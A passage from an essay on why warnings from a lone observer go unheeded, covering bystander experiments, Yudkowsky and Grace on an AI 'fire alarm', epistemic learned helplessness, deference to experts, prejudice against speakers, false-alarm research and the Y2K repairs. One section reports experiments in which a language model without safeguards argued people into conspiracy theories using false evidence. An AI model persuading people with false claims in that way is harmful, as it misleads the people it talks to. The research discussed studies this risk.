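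A companion's calm can be good evidence of safety if that person would have reacted to a real fire, but it is poor evidence if they are waiting to see what everyone else does. When three people take their cue from one another, the calm of all three adds little to the calm of one. If the villagers see that none of their neighbours is packing, they should ask whether any of them has a reason to stay besides the fact that nobody else is leaving.

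The students who stayed tended to say afterwards that they had not thought it was smoke from a fire. They were right, so the experiment cannot show how many would have stayed during a real fire.

### Whether anything will serve as a fire alarm

Yudkowsky, who devised Pascal's mugging, used this experiment in an argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work that people do. He wrote that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, because most alarms are false. Its main use is to let people leave without looking like cowards, because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too.

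Yudkowsky argued that no development in AI will make it respectable to worry about AGI. However impressive a new system is, people who take it as a sign of danger will still risk embarrassment, so most will keep saying that it looks fine to them. Anyone who waits for worry to become respectable will wait until it is too late. He concluded that people should notice that embarrassment is holding them back and act on the evidence they already have.

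Katja Grace (2021), writing for the research group AI Impacts, agreed that fear of embarrassment probably makes people less cautious than they should be, but she thought Yudkowsky was wrong that a fire alarm makes everybody certain that everybody else thinks it is time to go. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors did not leave even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited for somebody to tell them what to do. If people often ignore alarms, an alarm cannot give everybody that certainty.

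Grace thinks alarms work mainly in more ordinary ways. They wake people who are asleep and alert those who have not seen smoke. The noise is unpleasant enough to drive people out, and in a school or an office somebody in authority may insist that they leave. An alarm also makes it easier for a nervous person to get up and look around, because they can point to something other than their own judgement. Other kinds of evidence can help in the same way, a little at a time, without any one signal convincing everybody at once.

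Her main objection is that people often act on dangers without an alarm. A few people worry and investigate, others join them, and concern spreads as the evidence builds. Her examples are damage to the ozone layer and early experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, which led worried biologists to hold a safety conference at Asilomar in California. She therefore rejects the choice between acting at once and waiting for a signal that will never come. People can decide how much evidence they need, keeping in mind that everyone around them is probably acting calmer than they feel.

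These examples show that a society can respond without an alarm, but not that it usually does so in time. Grace says that this gradual process does not look obviously good enough for AI. Her objection also does not undermine Yudkowsky's advice to correct for embarrassment, since she gives much the same advice. They differ mostly over whether public concern can grow gradually. If it can, it is worthwhile for a lone observer to convince one neighbour, even if the rest of the valley still laughs.

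Grace also points out that people have to build fire alarms. Somebody who was in no danger at the time decided how much smoke should set one off and what everyone should do when it rang. The elders could likewise agree on a quiet day that everybody will leave if small stones fall from the cliff two nights running, so that nobody has to be the first to look frightened.

### Ignoring a danger and disbelieving a speaker

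Nobody gives a warning in the smoke experiment or in most of the experiments with buttons. The students in the smoke experiment could see the smoke but had nobody willing to call it a fire. In the villagers' case, someone tells them that the cliff is falling, but they cannot see the crack.

The students who read descriptions of gambles had no reason to doubt the probabilities, and if anything they gave the rare results too much weight. This suggests that people who have no experience of a danger but believe what they hear about it may well overreact. If the villagers stay calm, inexperience alone does not explain it. They must also distrust Nuñez, or count their own safe years as evidence against his warning.

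People's actions don't always show whom they believe. In Barron and colleagues' study, the warning came from the experimenters, who stated an exact probability and had no obvious motive to lie. The volunteers who kept pressing the risky button may have believed it. Homeowners who let their flood insurance lapse may also accept the flood map. Cai and Song's farmers bought more insurance without changing their minds about the danger.

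Hertwig and Wulff acknowledge that research on the two ways of learning does not cover cases in which people have neither experience of a risk nor a description of its probabilities. They think the scientists in Wuhan who saw the first cases of COVID-19 may have been in this position. The villagers are in nearly the same position, because their only description comes from a man whose reliability they cannot measure. Studying that problem requires experiments that vary the speaker, as Collins and Madsen and their colleagues did with claims about cough remedies and stock-market crashes. The participants in those experiments had already heard of coughs and crashes, but Nuñez has to persuade people who do not believe that mountains exist.

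## Arguments the audience cannot follow

Nuñez could explain his reasoning instead of asking the villagers to take his word. He might say that water freezes in the crack every night and the ice pushes the rock further apart. The villagers would understand the words, but they know nothing about how cliffs break, and an equally fluent speaker could probably persuade them that ice holds a cliff together. Some people think the sensible response to an argument you can't judge is to ignore it, even if it sounds right.

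### Epistemic learned helplessness

The psychiatrist Scott Alexander defends this response in his Slate Star Codex essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, then the replies to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks, who all seemed to have overwhelming evidence but contradicted one another. Noah's flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the archaeology professors.

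His argument has three steps.

1. In a field that a person does not know, false arguments convince that person about as often as true ones.
2. Being convinced therefore tells the person little about whether the argument is true.
3. So the person should keep the view they held before, which in most fields means the accepted one.

Suppose true arguments about ancient history convince a reader 80 per cent of the time and false ones 60 per cent. When an argument convinces her, the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 60, or 1.33. If she gave an unorthodox theory a 5 per cent chance beforehand, she should now give it 6.6 per cent. An argument that leaves her unconvinced is more informative. True arguments fail to convince her 20 per cent of the time and false ones 40 per cent, so the ratio is one half, and the theory's chance falls to 2.6 per cent.

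Alexander says that he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that such an argument was right, but his own reasoning does not support that. An argument with a likelihood ratio of one leaves a 5 per cent chance at 5 per cent rather than reducing it to zero. For the villagers, leaving was worthwhile if the chance of a slide was above 1 per cent, so a villager who already thought a slide 5 per cent likely should still leave, even if he ignores everything Nuñez says about ice.

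### Do false arguments convince as often as true ones?

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran experiments that bear on Alexander's first step (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had them discuss it with a language model that argued for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. In the first experiment, 1,092 people talked to a model without its usual safeguards. Arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and arguments against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The difference in size between these two effects could easily be chance. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than those against them.

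So far the average result supports Alexander, but the largest changes of mind follow a different pattern. Of the people who heard the case against a theory, which was usually the true side, 16 per cent moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 per cent of those who heard the case for one. How strongly an argument convinces someone may therefore carry some information about whether it is right, even if merely being convinced carries almost none.

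In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told a standard model to use only accurate claims. It still lowered belief by 11 points when it argued against the theories, but it now raised belief by less than 5 when it argued for them. Much of the persuasive power of the arguments for the theories had come from false evidence. An audience could probably protect itself a good deal by having somebody check the facts, even if nobody could judge the reasoning. This is little help in the valley, where the most important evidence is a crack that only Nuñez can see.

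How convincing an argument seems is also a better guide to its truth in some fields than in others. Someone who could not have found a proof may still be able to check it line by line. Psychologists have found that the right but counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spreads through large groups when people can argue about it, but spreads little or not at all when they can only show each other their answers. The philosopher Dutilh Novaes (2023) thinks that arguing improves people's beliefs only where conditions ensure a good-faith exchange of ideas, as among mathematicians. Alexander does not dispute any of this. He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects and applies his policy only to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about.

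In a LessWrong discussion of the essay *Epistemic learned helplessness*, one reader distinguished understanding an argument from being unable to counter it. A villager who cannot think of a reply to Nuñez may still not understand him, and should not treat having no reply as being convinced.

Other readers gave two reasons to expect good arguments for false unorthodox views. Someone who believes the Earth is shrinking has probably studied the case for plate tectonics in order to attack it, while most people who believe in plate tectonics have never looked it up, so the first person might well win a debate with the second. Unorthodox views with weak arguments also attract few supporters, so the ones that reach the public tend to sound fairly strong. Both effects are reasons to assume a high figure for how often false arguments convince people.

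### Keeping the accepted view

The advice to keep the accepted view works only if somebody competent has examined the alternatives. Archaeologists can read Velikovsky and explain what is wrong with his arguments. Alexander also praises doctors for ignoring exciting new studies until other researchers have repeated and pooled them. But this checking takes years, which does little harm when historians are revising the chronology of the Bronze Age, while a cliff may fall before anyone has finished.

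If everybody followed the policy, a newcomer with a correct argument could never win. Alexander more or less concedes this. He says that people who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they can discover that something basic is wrong and get others to consider it. His policy is therefore reasonable for most people only as long as others do not follow it. In a large society, some specialist will usually look into a strange claim. The valley has no specialist in cliffs, so if the elders and the doctor adopt the policy too, nobody will look into the warning.

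The policy is less clear when there is no expert consensus. If nobody has studied a danger, the accepted view may only reflect a habit of not thinking about it. Listeners can still discount arguments they cannot judge, but they must also discount the reassuring ones. If an elder offers an ingenious proof that the roof of the world cannot fall, the villagers should give its ingenuity no more weight than that of Nuñez's arguments. They then have to decide from the past record, the stakes and whatever they can learn about the speaker, and they may still decide to leave.

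### Why the observer expects people to understand

To Nuñez, the villagers' caution may look like stupidity, partly because small doubts add up over a long argument. If his argument has ten steps and he is 99 per cent sure of each one, given the steps before it, he should be about 90 per cent sure that the whole argument is sound. A villager who is 90 per cent sure of each step should be only about 35 per cent sure of the whole. If they go through the argument together, they will seem to agree at every step, and Nuñez may be baffled when the villager rejects the conclusion.

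People also find it hard to imagine not knowing something they know. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber measured this in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). They gave 51 business students financial reports on eight companies and asked them to predict each company's 1980 earnings. Other students then received the same reports with the true 1980 earnings added and guessed the first group's average prediction. Their guesses were too close to the true earnings. Students who made the same guess without knowing the true earnings did not show this bias.

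The report on Diamond Shamrock, a chemicals company, for example, mentioned that an acquisition had reduced 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share, to $3.37, and would matter less in 1980. A reader who knows that earnings then rose to $3.66 sees the remark as an obvious clue and can easily assume that everyone else noticed it.

Camerer and colleagues describe the bias with a simple formula:

estimate of what others think = *w* × what the informed person thinks + (1 − *w*) × what the others really think

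If *w* is 0, the person has no bias, and if *w* is 1, the person assumes that everybody else knows what they know. Suppose Nuñez is 90 per cent sure that the cliff will fall, and his explanation has made the villagers only 10 per cent sure. If *w* is one half, he will think they are 50 per cent sure. He will then suppose that they believe him enough to leave and are staying out of laziness or spite, when he has barely begun to persuade them.

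The bias was hard to remove. Students still showed it when they earned a dollar for each guess within 10 per cent of the right answer, and telling some of them the right answer after every guess made no clear difference. The bias fell by about half only when students traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions, partly because the less biased traders were slightly more active. A lone observer has nobody to trade with and, unlike the students, may never find out how little the audience understood.

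The gap was even larger in a better-known experiment. In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a graduate student at Stanford, asked people to tap out the rhythms of familiar songs for listeners to identify. The tappers expected listeners to identify about half of the songs, according to Gizmodo. The listeners identified 3 out of 120, or 2.5 per cent, according to the University of Arizona. They heard only the taps, without the tune that the tappers could hear in their heads. The physicist Wieman (2007) uses this twentyfold overestimate to explain why well-meaning physicists teach badly.

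### Relying on people who know more

Villagers who cannot judge the argument can try to judge the man making it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that this is not an inferior way to form a belief, because a person can have good reasons to believe something just by having good reasons to think that somebody else has good reasons to believe it. Physicists would know far less physics if they insisted on checking everything themselves. Hardwig describes a physics paper whose 99 authors searched through hundreds of thousands of particle interactions to find 47 of the kind they wanted. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper.

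Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. Laypeople can raise objections but should let the experts judge those objections, and may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to them. He allows an exception when there is reason to think an expert is lying, biased or giving in to pressure from colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the arguments directly.

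Nuñez is the only expert on visible signs in the valley, so this reasoning ought to favour him. But Hardwig accepts that people cannot defer to an expert if they have no way to find out who the expert is. Usually they can ask someone better informed, who can recommend someone better informed still. In the valley, these recommendations lead to the doctor, who knows a lot about bodies but nothing about sight.

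When experts disagree and nobody can rank them, Hardwig thinks laypeople must either suspend belief or settle the question on admittedly non-rational grounds. Even if the villagers suspend belief about the cliff, they still have to decide where to sleep.

### Five kinds of evidence about experts

Alvin Goldman was more hopeful that laypeople could choose well. His *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use when two supposed experts disagree. Most of them are indirect cues, meaning signs of a speaker's reliability that a hearer can judge without understanding the subject. A lone observer is at a disadvantage on several of them.

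| Kind of evidence | What a lone observer can offer |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Plenty, though the audience can judge little beyond how well he handles objections |
| Agreement from other experts | None, as long as nobody else has his evidence or skill |
| Credentials and other experts' ratings | None if nobody shares his skill, and otherwise only proof of general competence |
| Interests and biases | As much as anyone else |
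| Track record | None for a new kind of disaster, but perhaps some for related predictions |

Novices who cannot follow an argument can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other answers none. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first expert knows more. He is warier of quick, smooth answers, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses give those too. Both a crank and a lone observer who has thought about little else for months will probably have an answer to every objection.

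Having no supporters is less damaging than it may look. A second climber who just repeated Nuñez would add nothing to his warning. Goldman shows that even a follower who agrees only 40 per cent of the time adds nothing if the follower is as likely to agree with a mistaken leader as with a correct one. Likewise, if the elders all learned from the same teachers that the roof of the world is smooth and solid, their agreement is little better evidence than one elder's opinion.

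Goldman also points out that a person's agreement can add weight to a claim even if they have no separate evidence. They only need to listen to the reasons, look for flaws the speaker had not considered, and be ready to disagree if they find one. One stubborn villager who looked for flaws in Nuñez's account and found none would help him more than a crowd of admirers.

Money and other interests are often the easiest things for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites an analysis of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Nuñez has no money at stake, but after so much ridicule he would surely like to be proved right. The elders also have an interest, because they would lose a week's work in the fields and some of their authority if they acted on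 his warning.

Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence of all. A novice can sometimes check one, because a question that only experts can answer today may become one that anyone can answer later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things, especially when there were many possible wrong answers, must know something that other people do not.

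Someone who warns of an unprecedented event has no track record of predicting such events for the audience to check. Nuñez cannot have a record of predicting collapsing mountains in a valley where none has collapsed. At best he has a record on smaller matters, or can arrange a demonstration that the villagers can follow without sight. Goldman admits that even in ordinary cases novices only occasionally know experts' track records.

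Novices may also need some expertise to use the cues properly, because they have to recognize whether an answer meets an objection and whether a credential is relevant to the question. The villagers think their doctor is well qualified to assess Nuñez, but his competence on most medical questions doesn't extend to sight.

### Why people who study an argument tend to accept it

Suppose several villagers sit down to hear Nuñez's argument, and nearly all those who stay to the end believe him. They might tell the rest that everyone who has looked into it properly agrees. The economist Philip Trammell has explained that this kind of agreement is weak evidence because people who find the first part of an argument unconvincing tend to stop listening. The later parts then reach only those whom the earlier parts persuaded.

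For example, suppose an argument has ten steps, and four out of five people who hear each step accept it. A thousand people start listening, and each leaves on reaching a step they reject. About 134 hear the last step and 107 of them accept it, so 80 per cent of the people who heard the whole argument believe it. If all thousand had stayed to the end, only the same 107, or 11 per cent, would have accepted every step.

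The believers also get a misleading impression of the sceptics. Each sceptic gave up on the argument at a step that most people who heard it accepted, so each one seems to the believers to have made an unusual mistake, even though the sceptics are the great majority. An implausible early step also drives away critics who might have found faults in the later ones.

The believers may still be right, since the numbers are the same for a sound argument and an unsound one if the steps seem equally plausible. Volcanologists are also people who found the first lectures on volcanoes convincing, but they can check their beliefs against instruments and past eruptions, while Nuñez's converts have only the argument.

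A fairer test would be to choose the listeners at random and have all of them listen to the end. If they agreed, it would show that the argument's support did not come only from people inclined to accept it, though it would not prove the argument sound. Researchers have tried something similar with forecasters, using arguments about human extinction, and the forecasters hardly changed their minds.

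### Prejudice about the speaker

Indirect cues also include traits unrelated to reliability, such as a speaker's accent, sex or race. In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker called it "testimonial injustice" when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. One of her main examples is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which Tom Robinson, a black man in 1930s Alabama, truthfully denies attacking a white woman. The evidence supports him, but prejudice keeps the white jury from believing him.

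A moderate prejudice can make people ignore a good warning. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, Nuñez's warning raised the chance of a slide from 0.1 to about 8 per cent. If the villagers assume that a foreigner raises ten times as many false alarms as a neighbour does, the likelihood ratio falls from 90 to 9 and the chance of a slide falls to 0.9 per cent. That is just below the 1 per cent at which they should leave, so they would stay, even though they would leave if a neighbour with the same record gave the same warning.

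A hearer can underestimate a speaker through an honest mistake about how reliable they are, which is not an injustice in Fricker's sense. The villagers gave Nuñez chances to prove that he could see, and he failed. But prejudice, unlike an honest mistake, resists evidence. If the elders would still call him an idiot after he passed a fair test, the failed tests were never their real reason for calling him one.

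Disbelief also harms the speaker. Townley (2003), in *Trust and the curse of Cassandra*, argues that philosophers focus too much on whether trusting people is a good way to acquire knowledge. She uses Cassandra's story to illustrate that being trusted matters in itself, because nobody can take full part in a community of knowers without it. A lone observer who is disbelieved also misses the questions from colleagues that help other people improve their ideas, because nobody looks for weak points in the claims of someone they think is mad. Nuñez may therefore go on making mistakes about the cliff that one interested neighbour could have corrected.

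A diagnosis of mental illness can discredit a speaker more thoroughly than ordinary prejudice. When Martha Mitchell, the wife of President Nixon's Attorney General, John Mitchell, said that White House officials were breaking the law, people attributed her claims to mental illness. She also said that a guard had kept her in a California hotel and that somebody had drugged her to stop her telephoning reporters. The Watergate scandal confirmed her claims about the White House, and in 1975 James McCord, one of the Watergate burglars, confirmed that she had been held by force. The psychologist Brendan Maher named the Martha Mitchell effect after her. It occurs when a clinician mistakes a patient's accurate account of real events for a delusion.

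Clinicians can make this mistake without ill will. They hear many stories about surveillance, poisoning and unfaithful spouses, and rarely have the time or the means to find out which are true. If most such stories from their patients are false, the base rate gives them reason to doubt the next one, but they are wrong to treat that doubt as a clinical finding. A doctor who diagnoses a delusion only because the story is improbable, and then rejects the story because the patient is deluded, has counted the same improbability twice.

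To avoid this, a doctor can ask whether the patient would still seem ill if the story were true. By that test, Martha Mitchell would have seemed frightened for good reason. The villagers' doctor can also cite Nuñez's swollen eyes as a sign of illness, but they would look the same if everything he said were true.

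## False alarms and warnings that prevent what they predict

People can stop trusting someone who warns too often, even if nobody thinks that person is mad. In a modern version of Aesop's fable, a boy hears a rustle in the bushes and cries that there is a 5 per cent chance of a wolf. His neighbours run out, see no wolf and call him an alarmist. Fewer come the next time, and nobody comes the third time, when a wolf arrives and eats everyone.

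If the boy is right that each warning means a 5 per cent chance of a wolf, 19 out of 20 warnings will come to nothing on average, so one quiet night is hardly any evidence against him. A long run of quiet nights is stronger evidence, because the probability that n warnings in a row come to nothing is 0.95^n, which falls to about 5 per cent after 60 warnings.

His neighbours may have to decide well before then whether to keep getting out of bed when he warns them. Suppose they start out thinking his warnings are as likely to be informative as meaningless. An informative warning means a 5 per cent chance of a wolf, while a meaningless one leaves the chance at 1 in 1,000, as on any other night.

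| Warnings so far, all false | Chance of such a run if each meant 5% | Probability that his warnings do mean 5% | Chance of a wolf at the next warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 49% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 38% | 1.9% |
| 30 | 21% | 18% | 0.99% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% | 0.3% |

If people should act on any chance of disaster above 1 per cent, as the villagers below the cliff should, they should respond to the first thirty warnings, even if all are false alarms, and ignore the thirty-first, whereas the neighbours in the fable stopped responding after two.

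A boy who warned of a 95 per cent chance each night would deserve much less patience. If he were right, a quiet night would have only a 5 per cent chance, so a single one would count against him about as heavily as 60 would against the boy who said 5 per cent. People who forget the number, or never hear it because a newspaper left it out, may judge a careful speaker as if he had claimed to be certain. But a low number also helps cranks, because a boy who invents his 5 per cent can carry on for a long time before enough quiet nights pass to discredit him.

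### Tornado warnings

*Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74 per cent of US tornado warnings over a five-year period were false alarms, meaning that no tornado touched down in the area and period the warning covered. This figure is a false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that prove false. A forecaster, like Nuñez, can have a low false-alarm rate but a high ratio, because quiet days far outnumber dangerous ones.

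In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied the "false alarm effect", in which a threat that fails to arrive makes the next warning less credible. He considered whether the effect depends on how close together the warnings come and how probable the threat is, and whether explaining the cause of a false alarm can restore trust. Most later research on real hurricanes, floods and tornadoes found no such effect.

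Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, analysed casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 per cent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 per cent.

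Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 residents of counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning, after 17 storms between 2008 and 2010. They asked what people had done in response, which casualty figures do not show. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken any protective action. In the statistical model, the odds of acting were about 18 per cent lower when the false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher.

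Most of these people had not noticed the false alarms. When asked how frequent false alarms were in their area, on a scale from 1 to 10, 65 per cent answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false alarms. How frequent people thought false alarms were did not predict whether they acted. False alarms seem unlikely to discourage people who think there are hardly any, so some other difference between the counties may explain the result. Trainor and colleagues themselves urge caution, and only 11 per cent of the households they tried to reach took part.

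A larger study, Lim, Liu and Egnoto's *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no effect. On average, respondents put their local false-alarm ratio at 39 per cent, but it was about 87 per cent. The true ratio did not predict whether they said they had acted on a past warning, and people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. The published figures make an effect as large as the one in the telephone survey unlikely in these states. But Lim and colleagues relied on memories of tornadoes that might have happened long before, whereas the telephone interviews took place within a month.

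Participants in the 2019 study also said they felt mostly relief and gratitude after a false alarm, and no more anger than they had felt during the warning. Some 58 per cent said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 55 per cent said they would be more likely to look for further information before deciding whether to act. This tendency to check first may matter more when there is little time.

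Something similar seems to have happened in the town of Carnation, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. After repeated false alarms, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said she would still feel a rush of panic, but would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real. If the villagers also waited to find out whether Nuñez was right, they would be under the cliff when it fell.

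### Experiments with false alarms

Places with many false alarms differ from other places in many ways, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the alarms with surveys. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding at random who receives more false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had people use temperature forecasts and a computer's advice to decide whether to salt a town's roads overnight. More false alarms made the 354 participants moderately less willing to take the advice, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

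*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) describes an online experiment in Britain that lasted ten imaginary seasons. Each season, participants had 500 points, saw the forecast probability of extreme weather, and said how much they would pay for complete protection. They received a warning whenever the forecast was 60 per cent or higher. For the first nine seasons, some participants had accurate forecasts and received false alarms in about 14 per cent of seasons. Others had forecasts that exaggerated the danger and received false alarms in about 47 per cent.

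People who had experienced more false alarms offered less for protection when they received a warning, but this effect was much smaller than that of the stated probability. They still offered more when the forecast gave an 80 per cent chance of disaster than when it gave a 60 per cent chance. A lone observer who has already raised one false alarm may therefore do better to tell people how likely the disaster is than to insist that it is coming.

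The experiment also tested the opposite mistake, failing to warn of extreme weather. Participants whose forecasts often made this mistake later paid more for protection, whether or not they received a warning. So people who have lived through a disaster that forecasters missed may become more willing to listen to a warning.

In October 2024, Israel's earthquake warning system misidentified a planned military explosion as a magnitude 5.2 earthquake and sent alerts to more than a million people. It was the system's first public alert, and it came after a year of almost daily missile alerts. *Monitoring public reaction to an unnecessary earthquake early warning alert* (Yagoda-Biran, Nof and Zwebner, 2026) reports a survey of 1,043 people soon afterwards, some of whom had received the alert. Most remained willing to follow earthquake warnings and were fairly tolerant of false ones, though less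 tolerant than they were of false missile alerts. This is encouraging, but the survey covered only one false alarm and relied on what people said they would do.

All these warnings came from institutions that people knew, about dangers they had heard of. People keep listening to tornado forecasters even when they are wrong three times out of four, partly because everybody knows that tornadoes exist. The villagers do not know that cliffs can fall, so they would take Nuñez's first false alarm as confirmation that cliffs do not fall.

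### Heuristics that almost always work

If people punish false alarms, an expert's safest course is never to raise an alarm. Scott Alexander illustrates this with a parable about a queen who rules a volcanic island. The volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, and she appoints a society of volcanologists to warn her. Some study the lava honestly, while others belong to a secret cult and consult a rock carved with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING". Whenever an honest volcanologist raises a false alarm, the queen punishes him and promotes the confident cultists. After five hundred years only cultists are left, the volcano erupts, and everyone dies.

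Alexander calls rules like the one on the rock "heuristics that almost always work". A cultist is right in 99.9 per cent of years, and has about a 61 per cent chance of making no mistake in five centuries. An honest volcanologist as accurate as Nuñez, with one false alarm for every hundred quiet years, would be right in only 99 per cent of years and make about ten times as many mistakes as the cultist. Yet when he warns of an eruption, the queen should consider one about eighty times more probable than before. She learns nothing from the cultist's reassurance, because he would give it whatever the volcano was doing.

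The cultists do further harm if the queen takes their agreement as evidence. She may begin 99.9 per cent sure there will be no eruption, hear a dozen experts agree, and become 99.999 per cent sure. But the experts all used the same rule she started with, so she should have stayed at 99.9 per cent.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Rock is Strong*, replies that the queen is mostly to blame. She asked for warnings but rewarded people for saying all was well, and the volcanologists responded to the rewards. He suggests that she appoint someone to judge whether the signs justified each warning, and reward the warning if they did, even if no eruption followed. She could also set up three departments that do not talk to each other, or secretly dump something strange-smelling beside the volcano and see who reports it.

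Mowshowitz also suggests working out how often alarms ought to sound and becoming suspicious if they stop. If honest volcanologists raise a false alarm about once a century, they have only about a 5 per cent chance of raising none in three hundred years. A silence that long would suggest that nobody was watching the volcano any more.

Mowshowitz disagrees with Alexander on other points too. He doubts that many simple rules are right 99.9 per cent of the time in real life. For example, a commentator who dismissed every predicted change would have been wrong about cryptocurrency and about several countries that became dictatorships. He also thinks that anyone who knows about such a rule should expect experts to rely on it, and should not become much more confident when they agree with it.

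Mowshowitz's most important objection is that ignoring warnings can be the right policy. Alexander describes a weatherman who never predicts hurricanes and becomes popular in a port because ships can always sail. Mowshowitz points out that if other forecasters' warnings mean only a 2 per cent chance of a hurricane, cancelling voyages may cost more than it saves, and the weatherman helps the town. If they mean a 20 per cent chance, he should lose his job. An expert who never warns therefore adds nothing to the audience's knowledge, but may still lead it to the right decision when the risk is below the action threshold.

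Warnings about real volcanoes can be worth issuing even if many turn out to be false alarms. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) used past records of ground movement to calculate how much money computer forecasts would have saved at several volcanoes. For Whakaari in New Zealand, they assumed that a false alarm costs half a million dollars and that one in five missed eruptions causes a catastrophe costing 20 million dollars. A missed eruption therefore costs 4 million dollars on average, as much as eight false alarms. Forecasts would have reduced total costs at Whakaari by 36 per cent.

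At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, the forecasts would have avoided about 90 per cent of the losses despite 40 false alarms, because a false alarm there only closes hiking trails. That result depends on a single eruption, and on people obeying an alert after 40 false ones. At Ruapehu in New Zealand, forecasts had cost more than doing nothing by the end of the period because no eruption had yet harmed anyone, so a ruler who judged the volcanologists then would have dismissed them.

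### Each safe dose

The boy who cried wolf warns of the same danger each time, but sometimes each false alarm encourages people to take a larger risk. In an essay broadcast on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), Alexander imagines a patient who wants to try 100 milligrams of an experimental drug. His doctor advises against it because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns him not to exceed 100 milligrams, then 250, then 500, but he ignores each warning and comes to no harm. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams, and dies.

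Alexander concludes that when someone says an eventual disaster may happen now and it doesn't, that is not a failed prediction. How much the safe doses should have reassured the patient depends on what the doctor believed at the start. For example, he might have thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the drug was harmless up to 1,000 milligrams, and that otherwise each of the four doses was equally likely to be the first deadly one.

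| Next dose, if all smaller ones were safe | Chance that this dose kills | Chance that the drug is harmless up to 1,000 mg |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mg | 12.5% | 50% |
| 250 mg | 14% | 57% |
| 500 mg | 17% | 67% |
| 1,000 mg | 20% | 80% |

Each safe dose makes it more likely that the drug is harmless, as the patient thinks, but also makes the next dose more dangerous than the last, as the doctor thinks. Both chances rise because each safe dose rules out one level at which the drug might have been deadly, leaving fewer levels where it still could be.

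A safe dose can be much more reassuring with other starting beliefs. If the doctor had thought there was a 40 per cent chance that 100 milligrams would kill, and a 6 per cent chance for each larger dose that it would be the first to kill, a safe first dose would have reduced the danger of the next one to 10 per cent. He would also have had to admit that his main fear was mistaken.

A doctor cannot use Alexander's argument indefinitely. If he says before the first dose how likely he thinks harm is at each dose level, each safe dose rules out some of the harm he feared, and a patient who has safely taken 1,000 milligrams has shown that he can tolerate that much. A prophet who postpones his predicted end of the world by a year every January, and is just as sure of it each time, is not reasoning like the doctor, because he never treats a quiet year as evidence against his prediction.

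### Warnings that people heed

Sometimes a disaster does not happen because people heeded a warning. In the Bible, the prophet Jonah announces that Nineveh will fall in forty days. The people repent, and God spares the city. Such a warning is self-defeating because it prevents what it predicts, and afterwards it may look just like a false alarm.

If the villagers left because of Nuñez's warning, the cliff would fall on their empty houses, and they could confirm that he was right by feeling the rubble. If they instead stayed and drained the water from behind the rock on his advice, and the cliff held, they could not tell whether the draining had saved them or the cliff would have held anyway.

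The year 2000 computer problem is the best-known modern case. Programmers had stored years as two digits to save memory, so many computers would treat 2000 as 1900. Experts warned that banking, power and transport systems might fail on 1 January. Governments and companies worldwide spent, by common estimates, 300 billion dollars or more repairing their software, and very little went wrong.

Many people concluded that the danger from the Year 2000 computer bug had been exaggerated and the money spent on repairs wasted. They pointed out that countries such as Italy and South Korea had done much less work and had hardly any more trouble. Defenders of the repairs replied that programmers had corrected many real faults, and that countries which started late depended less on old software and benefited from corrections that foreign suppliers had already made. Some faults that programmers missed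 did cause harm. A laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of more than 150 pregnant women and so gave them wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome.

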